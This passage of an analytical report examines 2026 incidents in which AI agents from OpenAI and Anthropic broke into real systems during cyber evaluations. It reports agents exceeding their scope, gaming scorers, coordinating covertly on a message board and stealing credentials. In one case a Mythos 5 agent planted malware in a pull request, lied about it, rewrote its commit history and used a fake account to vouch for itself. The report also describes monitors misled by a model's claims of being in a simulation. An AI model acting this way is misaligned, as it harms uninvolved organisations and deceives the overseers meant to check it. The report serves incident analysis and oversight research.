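Agents imagined that the scorer would fail any agent that had seen the generated flag before capturing the flag properly. They called such agents "poisoned" and argued that these agents had nothing to lose, since they had little chance of passing. One poisoned agent still had a very large budget when others urged it to end its run for an experiment. It agreed, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But when the agent that invented the reporting scripts had its own turn, it removed its script minutes before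 submitting. It had estimated that its experiment would help in under 5% of cases and might carry a risk above 20%.

By their own reckoning, then, the agents gave up little in many of these sacrifices. Cotra speaks of altruism but says it had limits, with agents accepting a risk when the others stood to gain a lot and often declining when they did not. But agents routinely shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and the investigators noticed none that used the board's discoveries while putting their own effort elsewhere. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, suggested that earlier training might have given groups of agents a shared reward. OpenAI says it trains its models to work together in settings where collaboration is useful. A habit of cooperation learned there would be enough to explain much of what happened on the board.

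Some people objected that Patel described the agents as too human. Cotra replied that models learn from human text and then receive rewards for reaching difficult goals, so it makes sense to speak of their motives, as long as nobody assumes those motives are the same as a person's.

### Joining an attack they called out of scope

Attacking Hugging Face was a side project for the agents on the board until the first malicious dataset worked early on July 11. The share of agents on the board that took part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. By that afternoon, roughly 60% of the messages and files concerned the attack.

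Wijk and colleagues describe, but do not reproduce, the prompt that OpenAI's report left out. They say the prompt made clear that agents should use only the intended flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, they found that agents often acknowledged that their own or others' actions were unintended. They found no agent that concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on.

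Ethical doubts rarely changed what an agent did. One agent recognised the datasets as malicious and stayed away. Another had a key that could reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided against doing either, but went on using stolen credentials. During the hacking campaign, a third asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the agent that had asked complied.

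No agent told a human. An automated search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six cases where an agent considered it. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, or that there was no user to tell. Cotra points out that the agents had full internet access by then and could have emailed someone.

Patel argues that such near-unanimity is less surprising among copies of one model than it would be among 700 people, because similar instructions and surroundings tend to lead each copy to the same choice. If that is right, the 700 agents made something closer to one decision repeated many times, and a developer cannot count on one agent in a large group to raise the alarm.

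### Answers, or information about the scorer

The two reports differ over what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online, and compares the attack to stealing an answer. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour, around 8 to 9 a.m. UTC on July 11, and list every reason each one gave:

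| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other runs, from a private dataset | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The same AI agents picked one main reason for each attacker. For about 60% of attackers, the reason was to understand the scorer, and for about 30% it was to find solutions or records of other runs.

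Patel put the finding more strongly, saying that a desire for the answers did not motivate the attack. The table does not support this, since 89 of the 100 agents were after solutions or records. The two aims also overlap. Agents that could already generate their flags did not need the answer alone, but they lacked a legitimate-looking way to get the flag. If the task was solvable, a record of another successful run could give them a real attack to copy, and it might also show how the scorer had judged that run. The first request on the board for Hugging Face credentials fits either aim, because the board's founder wanted a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at CyberGym.

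The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail, and agents that joined at other hours may have had different reasons. The investigators' account is still the more convincing one for that week, because it explains why the agents kept going for days after they had a working cheat. Keeping solutions offline removes the incentive for agents that seek only answers, but agents trying to learn how a test is marked could target anyone who might hold that information, even someone who has no answers.

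### The causes OpenAI found in its own training

OpenAI attributes the incident to impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages that led other agents away from their goal. It traces the models' behaviour to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, an automatic scorer rewards good results, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour led to the reward. If the model cheats and the scorer rewards the result, training strengthens the cheating too.

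OpenAI found examples of this in its records. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, using only the outputs it returned for different inputs. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the original library, copied it and received the reward. Another agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had far more permissions than it needed, and used them to change the time. OpenAI says that training rewarded this sort of probing too.

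OpenAI then used AI to search old chains of thought for similar cases. It found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that probing of off-limits infrastructure had increased during one of the internal model's training runs. Most of the cheating was milder, such as looking up answers on public websites. OpenAI notes that users sometimes want a shortcut, which makes it hard to train models to distinguish acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones.

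OpenAI offers a similar explanation for the message board. It trains its models to share work through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents without that tool left notes in shared systems. Other agents found the notes, and the resulting cooperation helped the agents earn rewards. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

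In the statement accompanying its report, OpenAI called the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The actions were misaligned with the agents' instructions, but they were also larger versions of conduct that OpenAI's training had rewarded.

Cotra notes, however, that the agents' projects were too long and too specific for training to have taught the whole plan. She thinks the agents combined trained habits with a general ability to plan. She also offers an explanation for why a model would try so hard in an evaluation, when no reward follows. A model that made an effort only in training would be useless to customers, so developers end up with models that keep trying everywhere.

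### What the figures on unsolved tasks show

OpenAI reported that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, although there were only 198 of them and 700 solved tasks. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one (0.93 ÷ 198 ≈ 0.0047, compared with 0.07 ÷ 700 = 0.0001). If OpenAI counted each task once, the board covered at most about 213 tasks, including at most about 15 solved ones, because there were only 198 unsolved tasks.

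This association is very strong, but it does not show that unsolvable tasks alone caused the behaviour. An agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, while an agent with an unsolvable task keeps working until its budget runs out. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to do more reasoning were more likely to use the board. Part of the 47-fold difference may therefore come from the extra time. Separating the two causes would require comparing agents that had worked equally long on solved and unsolved tasks, which OpenAI's report does not do.

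Most agents with unsolved tasks also never joined the board. OpenAI has not published how many agents it launched, but "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. If it spread them evenly over the tasks, at least 4,400 had an unsolved one. Only about 1,200 agents used the main board, so at least 70% of those 4,400 did not. An impossible task made an agent more likely to join, but other factors determined which ones did, perhaps the size of their budgets or whether they happened to examine the package service closely.

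OpenAI's models never solved 22% of the tasks, while the benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% are impossible, so "unsolved" and "impossible" don't mean quite the same thing either. A likely reason is that the developers call a task impossible if it can't be solved through the intended flaw, while OpenAI's version of the test also accepted flags that agents obtained in other ways.

The model's role is just as hard to isolate. Far more of the agents on the board ran on the internal model than on Sol, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell which model's agents were more likely to join without knowing how many of each the company launched.

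Another possible explanation is that a hacking exercise made the models more inclined to hack. Cotra doubts this. She cites a biology task in which an agent also broke its rules to get something it needed, much like the agents that searched for a missing protein file in May. She does think the subject of the test gave agents a reason to look online for software, which led them to the package service. Settling the question would require repeating the experiment with other kinds of impossible task, which the investigators could not do because OpenAI had closed off access to the main model.

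One OpenAI experiment comes closer to showing a cause. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks off-limits infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary runs, replacing the simpler prompts for research models with the harness and system prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, could cut the rate to less than 1% of its original level. The harness and prompt therefore seem to greatly affect how often a model attacks, even when its training stays the same.

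### The terms of the outside investigation

In late July, METR had proposed a standard way to investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log cases in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and to have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers.

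An investigation of this kind would ask what happened, whether the agents deceived people or would have done something worse in other circumstances, which parts of training led to the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would work. The investigators would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they would also retrain models with some of the data removed to see what changed. METR thinks this could take weeks or months.

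The investigation at OpenAI was much smaller, taking six days over three visits between July 29 and August 16. Wijk and colleagues had transcripts and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not run the main model. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the explanation based on training comes from OpenAI alone. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* noted beforehand, as METR had made clear, that the review would be brief and would not be a full root-cause investigation.

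OpenAI set the period to be investigated, June 26 to July 13, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. OpenAI added one of them, whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour. The period leaves out the first message boards in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster on July 19, arguably the most worrying part of the episode. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned remedies.

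OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information and allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The private version had more than 100, many of which the published report paraphrases. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They admit that some decisions about drafting and redactions were influenced by their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions.

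By the end of their first visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts. To check how complete these were, they picked random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. This check, which OpenAI repeated on a larger sample, showed that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them almost 1,200 transcripts from a broader search, which raised the coverage to just over 90%. Cotra says they learned nearly everything they know about the large projects during this last visit. Two days earlier, they still could not tell whether the talk of holds and vetoes meant anything or was a kind of play-acting.

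The AI agents that did most of the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. One of these agents missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An agent in the incident had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-looking description, and the AI agent reviewing the case did not clearly say that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that Sol was lying to them, but doubt they would have noticed if it had been.

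These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The number of messages and the size of the group come from records that the investigators could count and cross-check. The classification of motives and the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans depend much more on Sol's judgement.

### What the incident is evidence of

Cotra sees the incident as a large step towards AI systems that people can no longer control. She compares it with cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, which typically involved one agent editing its own tests over minutes or at most hours. In July, hundreds of agents pursued the same projects for days. They cooperated even at some disadvantage to themselves, and collected access and tools they had no specific plan to use. The motive table supports this last point well, as 66 of the 100 agents mentioned infrastructure or credentials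 and 44 were simply exploring.

Cotra's main reason for comfort is that the agents paid almost no attention to people. They rarely tried to hide from human reviewers, and on July 19 their activity in OpenAI's systems was conspicuous enough to set off an alert. She considers this comfort fragile because the agents took their plans from the ExploitGym paper, which describes an AI reviewer. If it had described human reviewers, she thinks the agents might well have tried to deceive humans just as ambitiously. That is a guess, but a reasonable one given how closely the agents followed the paper.

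Platformer reported that Cotra's account helped start a debate about whether lawmakers should do more to control the pace of AI development. The evidence supports her claim about the direction of change better than it supports any claim that the agents wanted control for its own sake. As far as anyone has shown, everything they did from July 7 to 13 was aimed at passing a test. Common Dreams quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute as saying that the attack "happened because the model wanted to do well on an exam". Cotra sees this as part of the problem, because a trivial goal was enough to motivate a serious attack.

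Something like this incident was likely to happen sooner or later, because many of the conditions for it were common and tens of thousands of agents were running at once. OpenAI had deliberately trained the internal model to be persistent and to cooperate, and more than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved. In May, agents in unrelated training runs had already built message boards and used other people's Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI's report also says that all current frontier language models cheat for rewards. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" and a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The exact chain of events was unlikely, and the experiment with the Codex harness suggests that customers would see this behaviour far less often.

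A more mundane explanation is ordinary security failures. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of AI systems, told Common Dreams that very few people understand the limits of sandboxes or of the tools given to models. Much of the evidence supports this view. OpenAI let agents in supposedly separate tests share one service and one credential, and it continued the test after the June 27 alert. Hugging Face had given a shared account far too many permissions. OpenAI says that groups of agents do not "rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that the usual principles still apply. If the test machines had not been connected to any shared service, the agents could not have formed a group as they did, let alone reached Hugging Face.

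Security failures explain how the attack was possible, but not why more than 90% of the agents on the board took part. They may also be harder to prevent than this reading implies. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to stop similar incidents as agents improve. OpenAI's repair in early July held for less than two days. A developer that relies only on containment has to close every gap before its agents find it. Many of those gaps would be harmless if the model stopped when it recognised that it was out of bounds.

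OpenAI could still test how much each cause contributed. It has kept the internal model in restricted storage and could run the model again in a fully disconnected environment, with solvable tasks, with impossible tasks that have nothing to do with hacking, or with a description of how the scorer works in the prompt. If the attacks disappeared once every task was solvable, OpenAI's account of a rare combination would look much stronger. If they continued, habits the model learned in training would be the more likely cause.

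## Anthropic searches its records and finds four intrusions, July to September 2026

OpenAI's disclosure of July 21 prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. On July 23 it began searching the transcripts of 141,006 test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found possible cases the same day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By July 24 it had identified three intrusions into real organisations' systems, the earliest from April, and disclosed them on July 30. It found a fourth in August.

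All four intrusions happened in capture-the-flag tests built by Irregular, a company that tests models for several AI developers. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. In each run, one instance of Claude worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

### The search and what it could miss

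Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, so it had AI agents do the first search. They missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate OpenAI's agents, and the fourth intrusion was in them. Anthropic might not have found it without an outside review to prepare for.

The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including all of those from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and many non-cyber evaluations, training environments and logs of helper agents. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude reviewed in the second stage. The scan found the four known intrusions again and no others of similar or greater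 severity.

The first stage could miss a run whose transcript contained no recognisable outside address. The second stage depended on Claude's judgement, which can fail. When Anthropic ran a different monitor, also based on Claude, on the transcript of the most worrying intrusion, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. The model under test had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated those statements as true. After Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

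The large scan did catch that run, which is reassuring, but finding four cases that were already known is a small test for a search of this size. The search also could not cover transcripts that only an outside tester holds, and its result does not show how many milder cases there were.

In July Anthropic stressed, correctly, that it had found the intrusions through its own proactive review, but it began that review only after OpenAI's disclosure. Before then, it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the evaluations had finished. The oldest intrusion, from January, went unnoticed for about seven months.

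### Claude Opus 4.7 and the company with a fictional target's name

Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. It attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without finding the flag. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found a real company with a nearly identical name.

The model wrote that it had reached a real website, and after counting 433 accounts it described them as real users. But it treated the site as part of the exercise, because the names matched and the test machine could reach it. It downloaded the users' email addresses, read their data and chat histories, and deleted an account. The attack ended when the site stopped responding.

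This run was the most aggressive of the four that attacked this company. Opus 4.7 also found accounts that other AI models had probably left, so Claude was apparently not the first to break in.

Anthropic later paused the transcript at various points and asked the model whether it had permission to access the system. The model answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model answered every time that it had no permission.

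### Claude Mythos 5 and the malicious package

Mythos 5 had to break into another fictional company. It read in a document that someone there regularly installed a certain Python package, but no package of that name existed on PyPI, the public registry. Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the target to install it.

By its 30th action, the model had reached the real internet with credentials it found during the task. To publish anything, it needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, and the email providers it tried required a phone number. It spent more than a thousand actions on this problem. It tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. Eventually it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked.

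Mythos 5 had considered early on that the environment might be real. It wrote that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet" and that publishing to the real registry would not be acceptable. It then dismissed the idea because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, although these were genuine, and because it took the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. Its training data probably ended before then, which would make a correct date look wrong. After that, it never properly tested whether the environment was real.

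Mythos 5 published three versions of the package, and 15 outside systems installed and ran it. The model took these systems for scripted actors in the exercise. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them for malware. One company's scanner exposed its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database.

According to Anthropic, PyPI's automatic security systems removed the package in less than an hour. Anthropic later sent PyPI's team indicators of compromise. Few ordinary programmers would have had a reason to install a package that had not existed before, which also limited the damage. Mythos 5 was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out.

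### The internal model that stopped

Anthropic's internal research model, which the company considers about as capable as Mythos 5, worked on its task as intended until the test environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. The model then searched for the machine and reached the public internet.

The model used about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) working out whether this internet was real. It found genuine security certificates, but some replies came back faster than it thought possible over a real connection. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet.

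The model then scanned roughly 9,000 targets. It decided that the machines next to its target on the network belonged to other competitors in the exercise and that it was allowed to attack them. It tried to get into several and succeeded with one, using well-known techniques. It downloaded files and installed a script that gave it remote control. About 200 actions after the main break-ins, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

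In July Anthropic took some comfort from this, because the model that stopped was the newest of the three it had found. The company cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. The September analysis weakened that idea. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had stopped, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

The model might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰). But if the same reasoning had kept leading it to continue, it could have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

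Letting the model quit worked much better. In another set of replays, Anthropic told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model then gave up every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

### An early Claude Opus 4.6 that tried to quit

The January intrusion involved an unfinished version of Opus 4.6. The model accidentally cut off its own target by giving the target a network address that another machine was already using, which made the task impossible. It recognised this and tried to abort, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the model's harness. It tried to give up seven more times.

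In between, it kept looking for the flag. It found a way onto the internet and reached a machine belonging to an outside party. A file there contained a password that gave it administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make access easier and read one person's personal information. The run ended when it used up its token budget.

This model assumed that the machines were part of the exercise, though it never claimed to be in a simulation. Only about 1% of its reasoning passages raised the possibility that the machines belonged to someone else. Anthropic has studied this case less closely than the others and is less worried about it, mainly because the model tried to stop. That seems fair, though the model kept attacking after each failed attempt to quit.

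### What one run in 23,500 measures

The first search found intrusions in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This is not the rate at which Claude attacks real systems when it has a live internet connection.

Claude could have obtained access in all 141,006 runs, but Anthropic does not say in how many it did. If only a tenth had a working connection, the rate among those would be about one in 2,350. The search also missed some runs with access, so neither number in the calculation is complete.

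A connection alone gives a model little reason to attack anyone. Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and the internal model all turned to outside systems after they failed to complete the task on the intended target or lost access to it. Four of the six runs came from one scenario with an unlucky choice of name. Developers most need to know how often a model attacks under conditions like these.

Anthropic tried to measure this with simulated capture-the-flag tasks whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, about 19,000 times the rate in the first search. The simulation probably overstates the danger, because the AI running it tried to provoke bad behaviour and Mythos 5 correctly thought the setting was fake. Still, the gap shows how much the overall rate depends on how often tests go wrong in this way. Two newer models, Opus 5 and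 Mythos 5.1, took such actions in 31% and 33% of runs.

### From operational failure to misaligned behaviour

In July Anthropic said the intrusions were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning one in which a model itself behaves in ways its developer does not want. It said the prompt had told Claude there was no internet, which arguably gave Claude good reason to think the systems it found were simulated. On August 31 it named two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and recklessness, but said the test set-up had also contributed.

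On September 9 Anthropic called Claude's behaviour misaligned. It now said that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards seeing the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real, and that Claude had been willing to risk harm to complete its task. Anthropic admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

The best evidence for the change comes from replays in which Anthropic altered part of a transcript and let the model continue:

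| Model | What Anthropic changed | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the package plan | Added signs that the internet was real | It said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but acted outside its sandbox about as often (roughly 45%) |
| Mythos 5 | Stated outright that the server was on the public internet | It never tried to upload the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one |
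| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of which systems were in scope | It stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came last, but in 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company had existed for years | It engaged with the site in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | It engaged with the site in 23% of replays, almost always only to read |
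| Internal model | Inserted a statement in its reasoning that the company was real | It stopped in every replay |

Weakening Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation changed what the model said but hardly changed what it did. If a sincere belief had been driving the attacks, there should have been fewer of them. Only an explicit statement that the server was real deterred the model, so it seems to have treated any remaining doubt as permission to continue.

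Another of Anthropic's comparisons is less convincing. The company showed the outputs from the Mythos 5 run one at a time to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly described its surroundings as real in response to only about 1%. But Anthropic asked the copies directly, while the original model often did not address the question. The copies also judged each output without the earlier context, which included a statement that there was no internet, a legitimate reason to doubt that a website is real. The comparison is fairer for the internal model, which was actively considering whether its surroundings were real, and the gap there is smaller, at 66% against 31%.

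Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, the tools' output suggested that it internally represented the environment as real. Such tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

Regardless of any of this, it is fair to call Opus 4.7's behavior reckless. Its output described the company as real and contained almost no questions about whether the model had permission.

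The July explanation is still partly right. Anthropic believes that none of the intrusions would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and the replays suggest that clear limits in the prompt would have helped. But the open connection, a configuration error, only made the break-ins possible. They happened because the models readily acted on a convenient assumption.

Anthropic was judging its own models, and it used AI graders for much of the analysis. But its September conclusion is less flattering than its July one, and it has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check that case. Anthropic says the models never pursued goals beyond their tasks, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. The intrusions were therefore much narrower than those by OpenAI's agents.

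### Why Mythos 5 was worse

Anthropic found no single cause in its training records. In about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 had excused reckless actions by saying that a website was simulated, and in those cases it was. Many training environments are simulations, so a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure.

Anthropic probably made things worse by choosing a version of Mythos 5 trained without a few exercises meant to teach appropriate boundaries. Such an exercise might present an impossible task and reward the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic had also trained a version with the exercises, but suspected that they made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic chose that version even though it did slightly worse on alignment tests, and now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake.

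A later experiment supports this. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through training and gave it a broader set of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the copy's median score was 2, compared with 4 for the released model.

Anthropic also built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of the released models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. This fits OpenAI's view that rewarding cheating in training contributed to the attack by its agents.

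### Irregular's account

Irregular published its own post-mortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, on August 14. It focuses on the real company whose name matched the fictional target's. Irregular normally checks that a fictional name does not belong to a real company or website, but it missed this match, which it attributes to "human oversight". Its instructions gave the model the simulated target's internal addresses, but a handful of runs went to the real site.

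Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. That made them hard to spot in logs full of attacks the models were supposed to carry out. Tests also typically had to finish within 48 to 72 hours. The company says it has fixed the problem and promises more manual review, clearer agreements with customers about each test's set-up, and repeated checks of fictional names.

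The two companies' accounts do not fully match. Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario and says the disclosures do not describe materially separate incidents. Anthropic says its three July incidents involved three different scenarios. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*). Irregular also said it had no evidence of a breach of customers' systems. Woodward pointed out that its customers are the AI developers who hired it, not the organisations their models attacked.

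It is also unclear who misunderstood what about the internet connection. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the misconfiguration. Irregular also says the access was unintentional, but argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, since real attackers use the internet. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* noted that Irregular gave few details about its fixes.

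Irregular also argues that the incident reveals little about any particular model, because the real site was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken into it. Most may have been capable of it, but models differed greatly in how often they held back. When Anthropic replayed the incident with different models from the point where Opus 4.7 had found the real company, Mythos 5.1 held back on the next turn in about 82% of replays and Opus 4.7 in about 17%.

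OpenAI and Meta confirmed that their models had also reached the internet through Irregular's tests. A spokesperson for Irregular called the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", according to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected any other customers, and its post-mortem a week later gave no total.

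### The victims and the outside investigation

Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to contact the first three victims on July 27. It reported on July 30 that the affected organisations had not detected the intrusions, although it had reached only two of them. Legal IT Insider's *When AI crosses the line* pointed out that the third might still not know, four months after the earliest incident, and argued that the number of known incidents depends partly on whether anyone looks for them. By September 9 Anthropic had notified everyone affected. It has not said whether the fourth victim had noticed the intrusion.

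On the same day, Anthropic announced that it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR gets wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with its investigators. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, compared with the six days that METR and Redwood had at OpenAI's offices, and both sides can extend it.

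If the eight weeks began with the announcement, they ended on November 4. As of November 23, METR's *Updates* page listed no report on the incidents. This is only weak evidence that METR had published nothing, because the page leaves out METR's August report on the Hugging Face attack.

METR published other work on Anthropic that autumn that is easy to confuse with the investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal August risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but requested no redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

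When METR assessed Anthropic's research, Anthropic let it publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose the redactions. If the incident investigation has similar terms, readers may learn what METR concluded about the four intrusions but see little of the evidence.

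## A British government test reaches a real software project, July to October 2026

On July 25, 2026, two days after Anthropic stopped its own cyber evaluations, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began a test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 later attacked two uninvolved software developers. AISI itself was running the model and had deliberately given the agents internet access, so the attacks did not involve an escape.

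### The test

The exercise compared a new cyber range (a simulated company network for agents to attack) with an older one. Seven models made 122 attempts in total, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4. AISI left internet access on so that the agents could download tools and work under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It also switched off the developers' classifiers, as is usual in such tests. The instructions did not tell agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed these instructions.

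In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to treat the task as impossible within its permitted scope. This resembles the impossible tasks in OpenAI's test, but it does not fully explain the overstepping, since agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warned against comparing the models by these totals, because one agent took most of the 17 actions. It is fairer to compare the share of runs that included such an action, which was nine of 43 for Mythos 5 (21%) and one of 35 for Sol (3%). This comparison is still rough, because AISI has not shown that it tested the two models under matching conditions, and some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind.

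### The malicious code and the fake accounts

After failing to get into the simulated network, one Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise. On the code-sharing site GitHub, it found a project whose name matched a word from the range's theme. That led it to a second developer, whose email domain also appeared in the range's network records. Both matches were coincidences. The agent concluded that a machine in the range would automatically install this developer's software, and that it could take control of the machine by hiding malicious code in the software. Attacking a victim through software it trusts is called a supply-chain attack.

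The agent spent 34 hours on the attempt. It submitted a pull request (a proposed change that a project's maintainer must approve) containing a working bug fix and hidden malware. If the maintainer had accepted it, anyone who later downloaded the finished program could have installed the malware too.

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the malware and warned the maintainer in the public discussion. The agent denied that the code was malware, rewrote the record of its changes to remove the evidence, and later claimed the code was an accidental leftover from private testing. It then used a second account to pose as a user of the software and vouch for the change, and the first account thanked the second for its independent check. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, Demir did not realise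 he was arguing with AI agents and began to doubt his own conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help examine it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the request.

The agent also sent the two developers files and messages under false names, and hid instructions in a bug report for any AI coding assistant that might read it. According to Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test*, it signed one report in Danish to convince a Danish-speaking maintainer. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the agent failed only because people were vigilant.

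Some agents also cooperated. One running Mythos 5 posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge. It deliberately published the credentials for its own account and later left instructions for coordinating, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Later agents found and used this material. The Sol agent got into a GitHub account that another agent had created, and separately put a malicious server online that could not have worked. The cooperation was tiny compared with the message boards at OpenAI, but it needed no shared internal service because agents with internet access can leave messages for each other on public websites.

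### Detection and notification

On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the pull request. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked, so the activity had gone unnoticed for about three days.

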